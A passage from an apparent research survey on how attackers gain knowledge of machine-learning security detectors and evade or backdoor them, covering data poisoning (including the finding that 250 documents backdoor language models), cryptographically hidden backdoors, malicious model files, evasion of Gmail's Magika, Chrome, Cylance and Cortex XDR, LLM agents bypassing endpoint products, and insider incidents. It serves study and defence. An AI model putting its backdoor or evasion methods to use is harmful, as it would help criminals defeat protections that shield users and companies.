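Moving from feature space to real files hindered the attacker more than losing access to the model did. In separate tests of defences, an attacker who had the model but could use only the 17 features reduced detection to 56%, almost the same as the 55% with a surrogate. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different runs, and Severi and colleagues rate direct access to the model as slightly better than queries. Of the malware files to which the researchers successfully added the trigger, only 61% to 66%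 still worked, though an author who writes new malware around a trigger could probably do better.

The method also worked on other file types. When 1.5% of the training set contained the trigger, a random forest detected only 21% of the malicious PDF files that carried it. For Android apps, putting the trigger in 2% of the training set cut detection to 43%.

A trigger that is easy to learn is also easier to find. A method that isolates unusual examples found all 6,000 poisoned files for two of the three ways of choosing a trigger, though it also removed between 11,000 and 15,500 clean files. The third way copies combinations that are common in harmless software, and the method found only about 200 of the 6,000 files poisoned this way. But that trigger was also much weaker, as the detectors still caught 83% to 85% of the malware carrying it even without a defence.

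*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) tries to avoid this trade-off. Malware authors have no reason to protect anyone else's malware, so its backdoor responds only when the trigger appears with patterns typical of the author's own programs. A defender who adds the right trigger to other malware will therefore usually see nothing wrong. The attack does not require control over the labels. The researchers built triggers from pieces of real Android code, and the attack worked and evaded defences that had detected earlier backdoors.

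### The share or the number of poisoned examples

Severi and colleagues note that commercial detectors train on tens to hundreds of millions of files, so putting a trigger in 1% of them would take at least 100,000 files, and possibly more than a million. Whether a real attacker could plant a working backdoor depends on whether it needs a fixed share of the training set or a fixed number of examples.

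For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, increasing the amount of training text in proportion. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked about equally well on the largest model, even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training text. One hundred documents did not work reliably.

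A security company should therefore not assume that a larger training set dilutes poisoned examples until they are harmless. The result applies most directly to detectors built from language models, such as an email filter fine-tuned to recognise phishing. It also gives companies a reason to track the number of examples from each source as well as the percentage.

It does not show that 250 files would plant a backdoor in a fraud or malware detector. The trigger was a rare phrase that meant nothing in ordinary text, so the unpoisoned documents did not train the model to ignore it. A trigger built from ordinary features, such as a file's size, also appears in unpoisoned files, including malicious ones. Those malicious files contradict the backdoor, and their number grows with the training set. Many tree-based detectors also ignore patterns that occur in too few examples.

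Producing gibberish is also a different task from labelling malware as benign. The language model only had to learn that one phrase precedes nonsense, whereas a detector has to learn to override other evidence that a file is malicious. Severi and colleagues varied the share of poisoned files but kept the training set at 600,000, so their results don't show whether the attack on detectors depends on the number of poisoned files or their share. Testing this would require repeating the attack with the same number of poisoned files in training sets of different sizes.

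If retraining gives less weight to older data, the attacker also has to keep supplying new examples. The bank detectors of Paladini and colleagues worked this way, so a poisoned payment would gradually lose its influence.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A supplier who delivers a finished model can plant a backdoor in it without slipping examples into anyone's data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases no efficient test of the model can reveal the backdoor to the client.

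One of their constructions works for any classifier and hides the backdoor from a client who can only send queries. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The dishonest trainer adds a hidden check to an honest model. If one part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the honest model.

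A client without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the honestly trained one differ. More test data does not help, and the two models are equally accurate on ordinary inputs. Seeing one input that uses the backdoor doesn't let anyone make another.

This construction assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Cryptographers can build them from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, a client who can inspect the model might notice the code or the part of the network that checks the signature.

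The other constructions hide the backdoor even from a client who has all the parameters and the training data, but they cover much narrower families of models. One family uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through many randomly chosen waves and then trains a simple model on the results. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

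To find the pattern, the client would have to distinguish ordinary random points from points that lie close to evenly spaced parallel layers in an unknown direction. This is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem, and an efficient solution would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a neural network with one layer of random ReLU units. It assumes that sparse principal component analysis, or finding a faint pattern in only a few of many variables, is hard in certain cases.

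No efficient attack on these problems is publicly known. The main US standards for cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers rely on lattice problems closely related to learning with errors. These standards include signature schemes that a dishonest trainer could use.

The proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from someone who has the parameters do not cover the decision trees common in fraud detection, or deep networks trained in the usual way. Such models may contain backdoors that are hard to find, but nobody has proved that clients cannot find them.

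The trigger must also fit into a real input. Commonly used digital signatures are hundreds of bits long. A malware file has room for one, but a payment does not if the thief can choose only its amount and time. An amount below €10,000, given to the cent, carries about 20 bits, and the second of the day adds about 16. A supplier could plant a simpler trigger in a payment detector, but the proof would no longer guarantee that tests cannot find it.

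Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can build a network so that further training by gradient descent leaves its behaviour unchanged. A client can remove the backdoor by training a new model from scratch, but then gains little from having bought the original.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The method relies on regularities in the correct answers. Suppose the correct score is close to a weighted sum of the features. The client can then ask the model about several random inputs whose answers together determine the score of a suspicious input, instead of asking about that input directly. Each random input is very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the attacker has no control over the answers.

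The client needs only queries for this, but the correct answers must have a known mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. The boundary between fraud and ordinary spending may have no such structure. If a weighted sum could nearly separate the two, the bank could train its own simple model and would have little need for the supplier.

### Model files that run code

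A pre-trained model can also harm the company that uses it without any backdoor in its parameters. Some model file formats can contain program code, which runs when someone loads or uses the model. If a data scientist opens such a file on the machine that trains the detector, the code has the same permissions as the data scientist's own program. Depending on those permissions, an outsider who uploaded the file to a public website could then read the features and parameters, copy the training data or change the labels, as a trusted employee could.

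*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) measured how often such files appear on public platforms. Its tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in a monitored environment and records the model's requests to the operating system. It reports a model only if the model takes a harmful action, such as sending private files to another computer.

ModelShield scanned 145,000 models uploaded between late March and early May 2026. It found 41 malicious models among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models, or about one in 2,600. It found none among the 40,000 from ModelScope and Kaggle. A later scan, which ran until August, found another 105 malicious models among about 224,000.

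Ali and Case describe only two of the first 41 as real-world malware. One was disguised as a language model and gave a remote attacker control of the machine. The file was about 10 kilobytes, while the real model would be about 300 megabytes. It had been downloaded 108 times in three days, but how many people ran it is unknown. The other sent information about the machine, including a list of its user accounts and its environment variables, to outside servers. Companies often store passwords and access keys in environment variables, so even a brief theft of this kind could give an attacker access to the training data.

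Four existing scanners, which inspect files without running them, detected 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41 malicious models. The comparison favours ModelShield, because ModelShield itself found all 41. On a subset of 10,000 models, the researchers also checked by hand everything the other scanners had flagged. They confirmed eight malicious models, of which ModelShield had found five. The true number on Hugging Face is therefore probably higher than 41.

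ModelShield did worse on an independent collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. It flagged none of the harmless ones but missed 37 of the malicious ones. Of those 37, 23 did nothing harmful when run, such as those that only printed a message. Others needed software that was missing from the test machine or were written for Windows. A real attacker could evade ModelShield in the same way, with code that waits for a certain date or runs only on a particular company's machines. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which is short compared with the time a company would spend evaluating one.

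Companies can also avoid the problem by accepting only formats that store parameters and no code, such as SafeTensors. This protects the training machine but not the detector, since a backdoor in the parameters survives in any format. ModelShield would not detect such a backdoor either, because a detector that wrongly labels a file as legitimate makes no suspicious request to the operating system.

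## Tests on detectors in commercial use

In most of the work described so far, researchers trained the detectors themselves, so they could decide how much each attacker knew. Tests on commercial products show how much outsiders can find out in practice. In the most thorough recent test, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues got a malicious attachment through Gmail by using a model that Google had published (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025).

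### One published model in Gmail

Running the most thorough malware scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail works in three steps. A fast scan looks for known malware, other software identifies the file type, and Gmail then sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, Google's open-source neural network, is one of the programs that identify the type. It reads 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of a file and chooses among 113 types. Google reported that Magika's accuracy allowed the company to scan 11% more files with its specialised scanners for malicious documents.

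Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the published version of Magika, and they sent several files through Gmail to check. The parameters were identical. Anyone who downloaded Magika therefore had white-box access to one component of Gmail's malware detection, though not to the scanners behind it.

Access to that component was enough because each specialised scanner examines only the files that Gmail sends to it. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF scanner never receives it, and the scanner for Windows programs doesn't check for signs of a malicious PDF. The attacker doesn't need to know how either scanner works. Magika's developers had warned that they had not built it to withstand attacks, but Gmail relied on it for some file types because it identified them better than the older tools did.

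Nasr and colleagues first tested 1,130 files, ten of each type, without requiring that the altered files still open. Changing 5 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, using only changes that kept the file valid. Changing 13 bytes was enough for 90% of these files, and with more changes the attack worked on all of them. The researchers note that the number of bytes is only a rough measure of difficulty. Nobody inspects malware by eye, so an attacker can often change thousands of bytes without any drawback.

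The 90% is the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share that Gmail delivered. The researchers tested Gmail's whole detection system with a single malicious PDF. They chose one that popular antivirus scanners did not recognise, so that the first scan would not stop it. Gmail delivered the altered version to a second account they controlled. They also had to change the file to get past simpler rules that influence where Gmail sends it. This change could stop the file from opening normally on some computers, though it did open on Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

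The test shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked. Nasr and colleagues also do not report how Gmail treated the same PDF with every change except those aimed at Magika, so the test does not isolate Magika's contribution.

### The secret key that Google added

Google's obvious remedy was to run a private model in Gmail that differed from the public one. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways of doing this against a grey-box attacker who knew the architecture, the training method and the defence, and had similar data but not the private parameters.

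Retraining the same network from a different random starting point helped against an attacker with one surrogate, who succeeded 35% of the time by changing 10 bytes, compared with about 90% with white-box access. But an attacker who trained many surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them came close to the white-box results. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads had the same weakness, and with enough surrogates more than 90% of attacks succeeded. Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training files had up to 10 altered bytes, and to below 90% when they had up to 15.

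The defence that Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten. One round is too weak to protect a message, but it mixes neighbouring bytes enough that an attacker without the key, who can still change the file, cannot predict how the change will affect the model's input. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes, although its accuracy drops when the defence uses more rounds. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

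Against this version, an attacker who trained 512 surrogates with different keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The original attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes, but comparing the two results exaggerates the effect of the key, because the original attacker also had the exact parameters. It is fairer to compare this version with the other private models, which attackers could defeat by training more surrogates.

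Nasr and colleagues conclude that the public model no longer gives attackers an advantage. That depends on Google keeping the key and the private model secret, since an intruder who copied both would have white-box access again. They also expect that an attacker could still succeed by sending Gmail many queries, and they found that changing very many bytes at random can make the defended model misclassify files.

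The researchers see drawbacks and benefits in publishing models that production systems use. Publishing Magika made the attack easier, but it also let researchers find the weakness in a real system and help fix it. They hope the case will encourage more open release, and they published the code for the defence but not for the attack. All of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and several had helped create Magika, so they were not neutral judges of its release. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that a company can publish a security model at less risk if it does not run an identical copy in its own defences.

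### Chrome's phishing filter

Google had exposed a detector in a similar way years earlier by building a phishing filter into the Chrome browser, which gave a copy to each of Chrome's more than a billion users. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, extracted the filter from Chromium, the open-source version of the browser. The filter was a logistic regression with 2,130 scoring rules, based on features such as phrases on the page and parts of its web address.

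Google had hashed the features to hide them, replacing each one with a code that nobody can convert back directly. But many were ordinary words or well-known web addresses, so the researchers could guess them and check whether the codes matched. They recovered 84.8% of the rules completely and another 9.2% in part, along with the weight of every rule.

They then altered 100 real phishing pages, first by adding features that lowered the score and then, separately, by removing features that raised it. The filter passed all 100 pages both times. On an imitation of a bank's login page, adding six phrases lowered the score from 0.9986 to 0.2784, below the threshold of 0.5.

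Chrome checked a page with Google's servers only if the local filter's score reached the threshold, so a page that evaded the local filter also avoided the server's check, much as a misrouted attachment avoided Gmail's PDF scanner. Chrome also had a separate blacklist of known phishing addresses. The researchers hosted the altered pages on their own server, so the test does not show how long a real phishing page would have lasted before Google blacklisted its address.

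Liang and colleagues do not report a response from Google. Google later added a neural network that classifies pages by their appearance. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this network and found that altered pages could bypass it completely while still looking convincing to a victim.

### Cylance's antivirus

The antivirus company Cylance, which BlackBerry owned, also installed its model on customers' computers. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product. Cylance had encrypted the model, but the key was on the same computer because the product needed it to read the model. Detailed logs showed each file's score, from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). The researchers also drew on patents and public talks.

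The researchers found that Cylance's detector had a neural network with about 7,000 features and a separate list of exceptions for particular families of programs. The exceptions suggested that the model had once misclassified these programs, and that Cylance might have corrected the error by giving their features too much weight. The researchers confirmed this by adding such features to a hacking tool, which raised its score from −852 to 999 without changing how the tool worked. The same method got the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 past the detector, along with close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

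The researchers describe themselves as inexperienced in machine learning. They did not compute a gradient or train a surrogate model. Because they could run the real model on their own computer, they could test an informed guess immediately and in private.

The researchers and Cylance disagreed about how serious the flaw was. BlackBerry (2019) denied that it was a universal bypass and called it a way around one component in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the success rate at about 85% according to the researchers and 50% according to Cylance's internal tests, and says an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

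Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July without telling Cylance first, as Loeb (2019) reports in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Cylance released a fix three days later. According to BlackBerry, Cylance added checks for manipulated features, trained the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

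The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published method but thought attackers could almost certainly use the remaining features to find other methods. In September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the method still worked on the home edition. Skylight had not been able to check Cylance's statement that the business edition was safe.

### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Proofpoint's email filter wrote its spam scores into message headers, which gave outsiders black-box access with scores as feedback. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, anyone who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the model and use it to write emails that scored better. Copying the model this way is a commercial example of the extraction attacks that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

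In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint explained that outsiders could obtain the scores if a customer's mail server returned undeliverable messages to the sender with the headers still attached. The company recommended that customers reject mail to nonexistent addresses earlier, and said they could also stop adding the scores to messages.

Proofpoint rated the flaw low risk, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied engine detected only spam, not malware, and the exposed score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block messages. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy would soon be out of date. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes.

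These points are plausible, but they come from the vendor, whose response reports no test of how many emails crafted using a copied model would pass the full product. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a summary of the case, attributes the work to researchers at Silent Break Security and states that they bypassed the live system. It gives no success rate from which to judge the size of the risk.

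### Apple's NeuralHash

Apple designed NeuralHash to recognise known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos. A neural network turns each picture into a short code, or hash, so that similar pictures get the same hash, and the system compares this hash with a database of known images. In August 2021, a developer calling himself Asuhariet Ygvar found the algorithm in iOS 14.3, the iPhone's operating system, and rebuilt it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* credits Cory Cornelius with using the rebuilt version to create a collision, two different images with the same hash.

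Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the one it would use for iCloud Photos, and that it had never intended to keep the algorithm secret, 9to5Mac reported. Outsiders thus had grey-box access to the planned system. They had a version of the model, but not the final parameters or the database of image hashes that would trigger a match, which remained secret.

The attacker's goal determines how much the missing database protects the system. An attacker needs a hash from the database to make an innocent picture raise a false alarm, but can hide a known illegal picture just by changing its hash, and can check the change with the model alone. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) tested both attacks on the extracted model. The researchers created collisions with small visual changes, and changed an image's hash both with and without the model's gradient. They also found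 that a hash reveals some information about the picture. Their results apply to the extracted version, since they did not have access to the final one.

### Endpoint products in 2026

Taking a product apart used to require a specialist's time, which gave vendors some protection. In June 2026, Chester reported in *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* that a language model can now do much of this work. Chester, who tests companies' defences for the security firm SpecterOps, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and later GPT-5.5-Cyber a copy of Cortex XDR, a Palo Alto Networks product that monitors computers for malware and suspicious behaviour.

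The language model extracted seven machine-learning models and built programs to run them outside the product. The model that classifies Windows programs is a set of decision trees with 22,977 features and a threshold of 0.88. The language model also recovered thousands of detection rules. Chester confirmed that some were real by triggering them, and used an exception in one to perform an action that Cortex would otherwise have detected. InfoGuard's *Decrypting and Abusing Predefined BIOCs in Palo Alto Cortex XDR* describes similar exceptions, some of which Palo Alto removed in February 2026.

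Chester writes that SpecterOps has done the same with every major vendor's product, but names no other products and gives no results for them. Chester also does not measure how often malware can evade the seven extracted models. Cortex sends data to the cloud for further analysis, so an attacker who has read everything on the local computer still does not know what that analysis will find.

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and McAfee, without examining their internals. They installed the products and sent them altered malware to see which versions they failed to detect. The products returned only a label but set no limit on queries. The researchers needed about 67 queries per malware file, or up to roughly eight million per product for the whole collection. They used the results to train a surrogate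 for each product that predicts both the label and the few parts of a file that cause the detection.

On average, the surrogates agreed with the products on 97.4% of new files, but two existing evasion methods that used only the surrogates' labels evaded the real products only 9% and 21% of the time on average. When the researchers changed the parts of the file that the surrogate had marked as decisive, the evasion rate rose to 84%, and it was at least 75% for every product. The methods also differed in how they altered the files, so better knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a surrogate's agreement with a product on ordinary files is a poor guide to how useful the surrogate is to an attacker.

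Yang and colleagues tested only the scan that antivirus products make of a file before it runs. The products might have caught some of the malware later from its behaviour or through a cloud check. The researchers ran 48 altered files to see whether they still worked, and 44 did. Antivirus products rely heavily on fixed patterns, so these results apply to the products as a whole and not specifically to the trained models in them.

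In *Mutate to Bypass*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the programs, so they tested behavioural detection too. They used a group of language-model agents against seven commercial endpoint products and got past each one at least some of the time. The highest evasion rates were 90% for Windows Defender and 86.7% for Trend Micro. The attacker had no access to the products' models or internal logic. It relied on public information about evasion and on seeing which programs the products blocked or reported. The paper calls this attacker grey-box, but its access was closer to black-box with queries.

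Organising the public information raised the evasion rates of small language models from 27–53% to 43–83%. An attacker can therefore gain a lot from general knowledge of the field and some feedback, even without learning anything about a particular detector's parameters.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, a May 2026 study, tested the antivirus engines on VirusTotal against malware from several public evasion tools. Most of the ten leading products resisted it well, but some of the other engines were highly vulnerable.

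### Access without theft

In each of these cases, the company itself had published the model, installed it on customers' devices, returned detailed scores, or sold a product that buyers could query as often as they liked, so no one had to steal a password or bribe an employee.

| Detector or component | How outsiders gained knowledge | Access level | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magika in Gmail | Google published the model | White-box for one component | The specialised scanners |
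| Chrome's phishing filter | Part of the browser | Nearly white-box | Some features; the checks on Google's servers |
| Cylance's antivirus | Part of the product, with detailed logs | White-box | The original text of some hashed features |
| Proofpoint's spam engine | Scores in email headers | Black-box with scores | The parameters; other engines |
| NeuralHash | Part of the iPhone's software | Grey-box | The image database; the final version |
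| Cortex XDR | Part of the product | White-box for the local models | Analysis in the cloud |
| Eleven antivirus products | Queries to installed copies | Black-box with labels | The rules and models |

Encryption and hashing delayed the researchers but hid only a few details, such as some of the hashed features in Chrome's filter and Cylance's antivirus. A detector on a customer's computer has to work there, so the customer can take it apart. Outsiders could not do this with the parts that ran on the companies' own servers, such as Gmail's specialised scanners and Cortex's cloud analysis. Banks are better protected because they can run their fraud detectors on their own servers. In payments, the closest equivalent to a detector on the customer's computer is the fraud score that companies such as Stripe show to merchants.

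The success rates in these tests don't measure how vulnerable commercial detectors are in general, because researchers choose products they can obtain and expect to beat, and they rarely publish failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues, for example, studied Magika because its parameters were public. Nobody has drawn a random sample of commercial detectors and tested them the same way.

The results also become outdated, though at very different speeds. Google's new version blocked the published Gmail attack, and Cylance released its fix within three days. Ordinary antivirus updates had much less effect. Yang and colleagues retested the same altered malware on later versions of seven products, and after seven months the average evasion rate had fallen by only about 7 percentage points. The largest drop was 16 points, for Windows Defender. An attacker's knowledge may therefore stay useful for months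 if the vendor does not know the attacker has it.

Testing with permission is easier than a real attack in some ways and more limited in others. Nasr and colleagues had Gmail's consent, received test files from Magika's developers, and did not have to worry that Google would close their accounts. A criminal would have to hide the preparations and could lose access after a few failed attempts. But the researchers sent malware only to themselves and stopped once they had shown that the attack could work, while a criminal could send thousands of altered files to real victims and would need only a few to get through.

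## Incidents of stolen access and insiders

In the product tests above, the companies themselves had given outsiders access to their detectors or the detectors' output. Criminals and spies have also broken into security companies, bought stolen logins and bribed staff. They often gained customer data or a private way to test malware, but none of the victims below has confirmed losing a trained detector.

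### Intrusions into security companies

In 2015, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky announced that it had found intruders in its network. It named their malware Duqu 2.0 and was confident that a state was behind the attack. The intrusion had gone on for months before Kaspersky noticed it while testing a prototype of a new product for defending against advanced attacks, according to Dark Reading's *Duqu 2.0 Attack On Kaspersky Lab Opens Chilling New Chapter*.

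The intruders wanted to know how Kaspersky detects and analyses malware, what it was investigating, and how several of its products worked, including one for preventing fraud. The company's chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, told reporters that the intruders had probably also watched which kinds of malware its staff examine by hand. Knowing this would help an attacker avoid human review.

Kaspersky said that its source code was intact and its malware databases unaffected. These assurances rule out tampering, but the intruders could have copied the code without altering it. Company officials acknowledged that the attack had exposed some intellectual property, though a Kaspersky researcher told Dark Reading that none of it was critical to the products' operation. The intruders may therefore have gained grey-box access to some detectors, but neither account lists the files they read.

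The company also argued that the attack was not worth it for the intruders, because some of the technologies were available under licence anyway and the intruders lost an expensive tool once Kaspersky's products could detect it.

Earlier intruders at security companies mostly wanted to reach the companies' customers. Uren (2025), in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, writes that in 2011 Chinese state-sponsored intruders stole the secret keys behind RSA's SecurID, a system of hardware tokens for logging in. Uren links the theft to breaches at three defence contractors the same year. Unlike a stolen login key, which gets a thief past a safeguard directly, a stolen detector only lets the thief prepare inputs in private, and the thief still needs a way to deliver them.

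In April 2019, a criminal group called Fxmsp claimed to have broken into three leading antivirus companies after months of trying. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim to have infiltrated three US antivirus firms* quotes AdvIntel, the security firm that reported the claim, as saying the group had taken source code from antivirus software, AI and security plugins. If the claim was true, the code could have revealed a detector's features and algorithm, but not necessarily its trained parameters, which developers often store separately.

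The group wanted as much as $300,000 for the code, according to SC Media's *Anti-virus vendors named in Fxmsp’s alleged source code breach respond*. The news site BleepingComputer identified the companies as Trend Micro, Symantec and McAfee, and all three played down the threat:

- **Trend Micro** confirmed a breach of one testing lab, but said that the intruders had taken only low-risk debugging information and that it had found no sign of stolen source code. AdvIntel disputed this and said it had evidence of terabytes of stolen code.
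- **Symantec** said the breach had not affected it. AdvIntel agreed, for lack of evidence that the group had Symantec's code.
- **McAfee** said it had found no indication of any effect on its products, services or networks.

The disagreement over Trend Micro leaves nearly the whole range of harm possible, because an attacker might learn almost nothing about a detector from debugging information but could learn about most of it from terabytes of source code.

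### Access to a product for testing

Cybercriminals generally don't attack security companies directly, according to Uren. They want tools that work against the companies' products, so they need copies to test on, which the companies try not to sell them.

SentinelOne sells software that monitors computers for malware. Its *Top Tier Target*, published in 2025, describes how criminals gain access to it. Sellers on criminal forums offer temporary or lasting access to the software and its administrator consoles. Others run private services that test a customer's malware against several security products. Criminals also find working logins in data that malware has copied from infected computers, and some groups have offered employees $20,000 or more for help.

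A ransomware group called Nitrogen buys official licences instead of using the black market, posing as a real company and approaching small resellers that do little to check their customers. Leaked messages from another ransomware group, Black Basta, showed its members testing against products from SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks before launching attacks.

This kind of access lets criminals find out privately whether a product detects their malware. Anyone who tests malware on an ordinary copy of the product risks exposing it, because the product may send suspicious files to its vendor for analysis. Uren explains that the testing services block that connection, so the vendor never receives the file and a failed test does the attacker very little harm.

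The access is still black-box, because the attacker sees only whether the product raised an alarm, as Yang and colleagues did with 11 antivirus products. Blocking the connection also prevents the attacker from learning what the vendor's cloud analysis would have found.

An attacker with an installed copy could take it apart, as Chester did with Cortex XDR, and gain white-box access to the models inside. The groups that SentinelOne describes tested the product or tampered with it, which takes less skill. Criminals with a login to the administrator's console can switch off protection or suppress alerts on a victim's computers, so they do not need to evade the detector.

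Attackers who test their tools privately can still expose themselves. In 2024, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, described an extortion case in which the criminals had bought access to a company's network. They installed older versions of Cortex XDR on their own virtual machines to test a tool for disabling security products of this kind. But the machines were connected to the victim's network, and the investigators used the connection to look inside them. They found copies of the tool, videos demonstrating it, and documents that helped them identify a man who they believe sold it and probably helped develop it.

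The attempt to bypass Cortex failed. The tool tries to stop a product from monitoring the computer and does not change how a model labels a file, so even a successful bypass would not have been evasion in the sense used here.

### Scanning services for criminals

The best evidence that criminals used private feedback before successful attacks comes from the case of Scan4you, a service that told customers whether antivirus software would detect their files. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* explains that malware authors use such services' results to adjust their files until fewer products detect them. Legitimate scanning sites share uploaded files with antivirus companies, whereas Scan4you promised not to.

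Ruslans Bondars ran Scan4you, a counter antivirus service, from at least 2009, and it had thousands of users at its height, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. He built Scan4you into the Citadel toolkit so that Citadel's users could test files without visiting the Scan4you website.

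The tested malware did a lot of damage, but how much the testing contributed is unknown. The Department of Justice does not report how many products detected the files before and after their authors changed them. A file that passed may also have evaded fixed detection patterns rather than a trained model.

Other services took Scan4you's place. On 27 May 2025, US authorities, working with the Dutch and Finnish police, seized AVCheck and three related sites. The related sites sold crypting, which disguises malware so that antivirus software is less likely to recognise it. Undercover investigators had bought services from the sites and confirmed that the services were designed for crime, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*). A customer could have a file disguised, test it, and repeat both steps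 if an antivirus product still detected it.

Criminals had used the sites for more than a decade, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, and the Dutch police called AVCheck one of the largest services of its kind. The FBI linked one of the crypting sites to the developers of the Ryuk ransomware and to at least 37 other investigations. These figures show that many criminals paid for such help, but they don't measure how often their malware then went undetected.

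The Record reports that crypting services cost $15 to $1,000, depending on how many tests the customer wants. Fxmsp asked up to 300 times the top price for its alleged source code. The code might have had other uses, such as finding security flaws, but a criminal who only wants to know whether a file will evade detection can find out much more cheaply.

### Insiders

In November 2025, a group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters published screenshots of internal dashboards at CrowdStrike, a large security company, and claimed to have broken in through a supplier. CrowdStrike replied that an insider, whom it had dismissed the month before, had shared pictures of their screen, and that nobody had compromised its systems. Arghire, in *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*, reports that the group claimed to have paid $25,000 for the data, access to the company's systems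 and login cookies. According to Unit 42, the hackers said they had agreed to pay that sum for access to the network.

The published pictures included a link to a login page, and neither account mentions any part of a detector. A picture of a screen could reveal a rule, a threshold or the score of one file, but it could hardly capture the parameters of a large model. To pass those on, an insider would have to copy files, which a company is more likely to notice.

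Other would-be insiders apply for jobs. SentinelOne tracked about 360 false identities and more than 1,000 job applications that it linked to North Korean IT workers. Some of these workers applied to the team that builds its threat intelligence systems. Uren reports that Alex Stamos, then the company's head of security, suspected they were interested in its many customers in the cryptocurrency industry. If so, they wanted a way into those customers' networks and may have had little interest in the detector.

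Criminals bribed support contractors at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2025 to copy customer records. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* lists names, addresses, images of identity documents, balances and transaction histories among the data, but no passwords or private keys. According to SecurityWeek, the records covered less than 1% of monthly trading customers, and the criminals also had internal support documents. If those documents explained how staff handle suspicious accounts, the criminals learned something about human review.

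The transaction histories are the stolen data most relevant to detectors, since they correspond to H in Carminati and colleagues' knowledge tuple. But the criminals wanted the data to pose convincingly as Coinbase and persuade customers to move the money themselves. Such a transfer comes from the customer's own device and login, so it lacks some of the usual signs of a stolen account. Coinbase responded by requiring extra identity checks on large withdrawals from flagged accounts.

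Thieves at Equity Bank in Kenya used a senior payroll manager's stolen login to make more than 40 unauthorised transfers. *The evolving threat from within* (ACAMS Today, 2025) puts the whole fraud at $11.6 million over 90 days and reports that some staff colluded. The bank dismissed or laid off more than 1,200 employees. The article does not mention the bank's fraud detector. The thieves may not have needed to know anything about it, because they had a login that could send payroll money and help from colleagues.

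### Inside the company but not at its models

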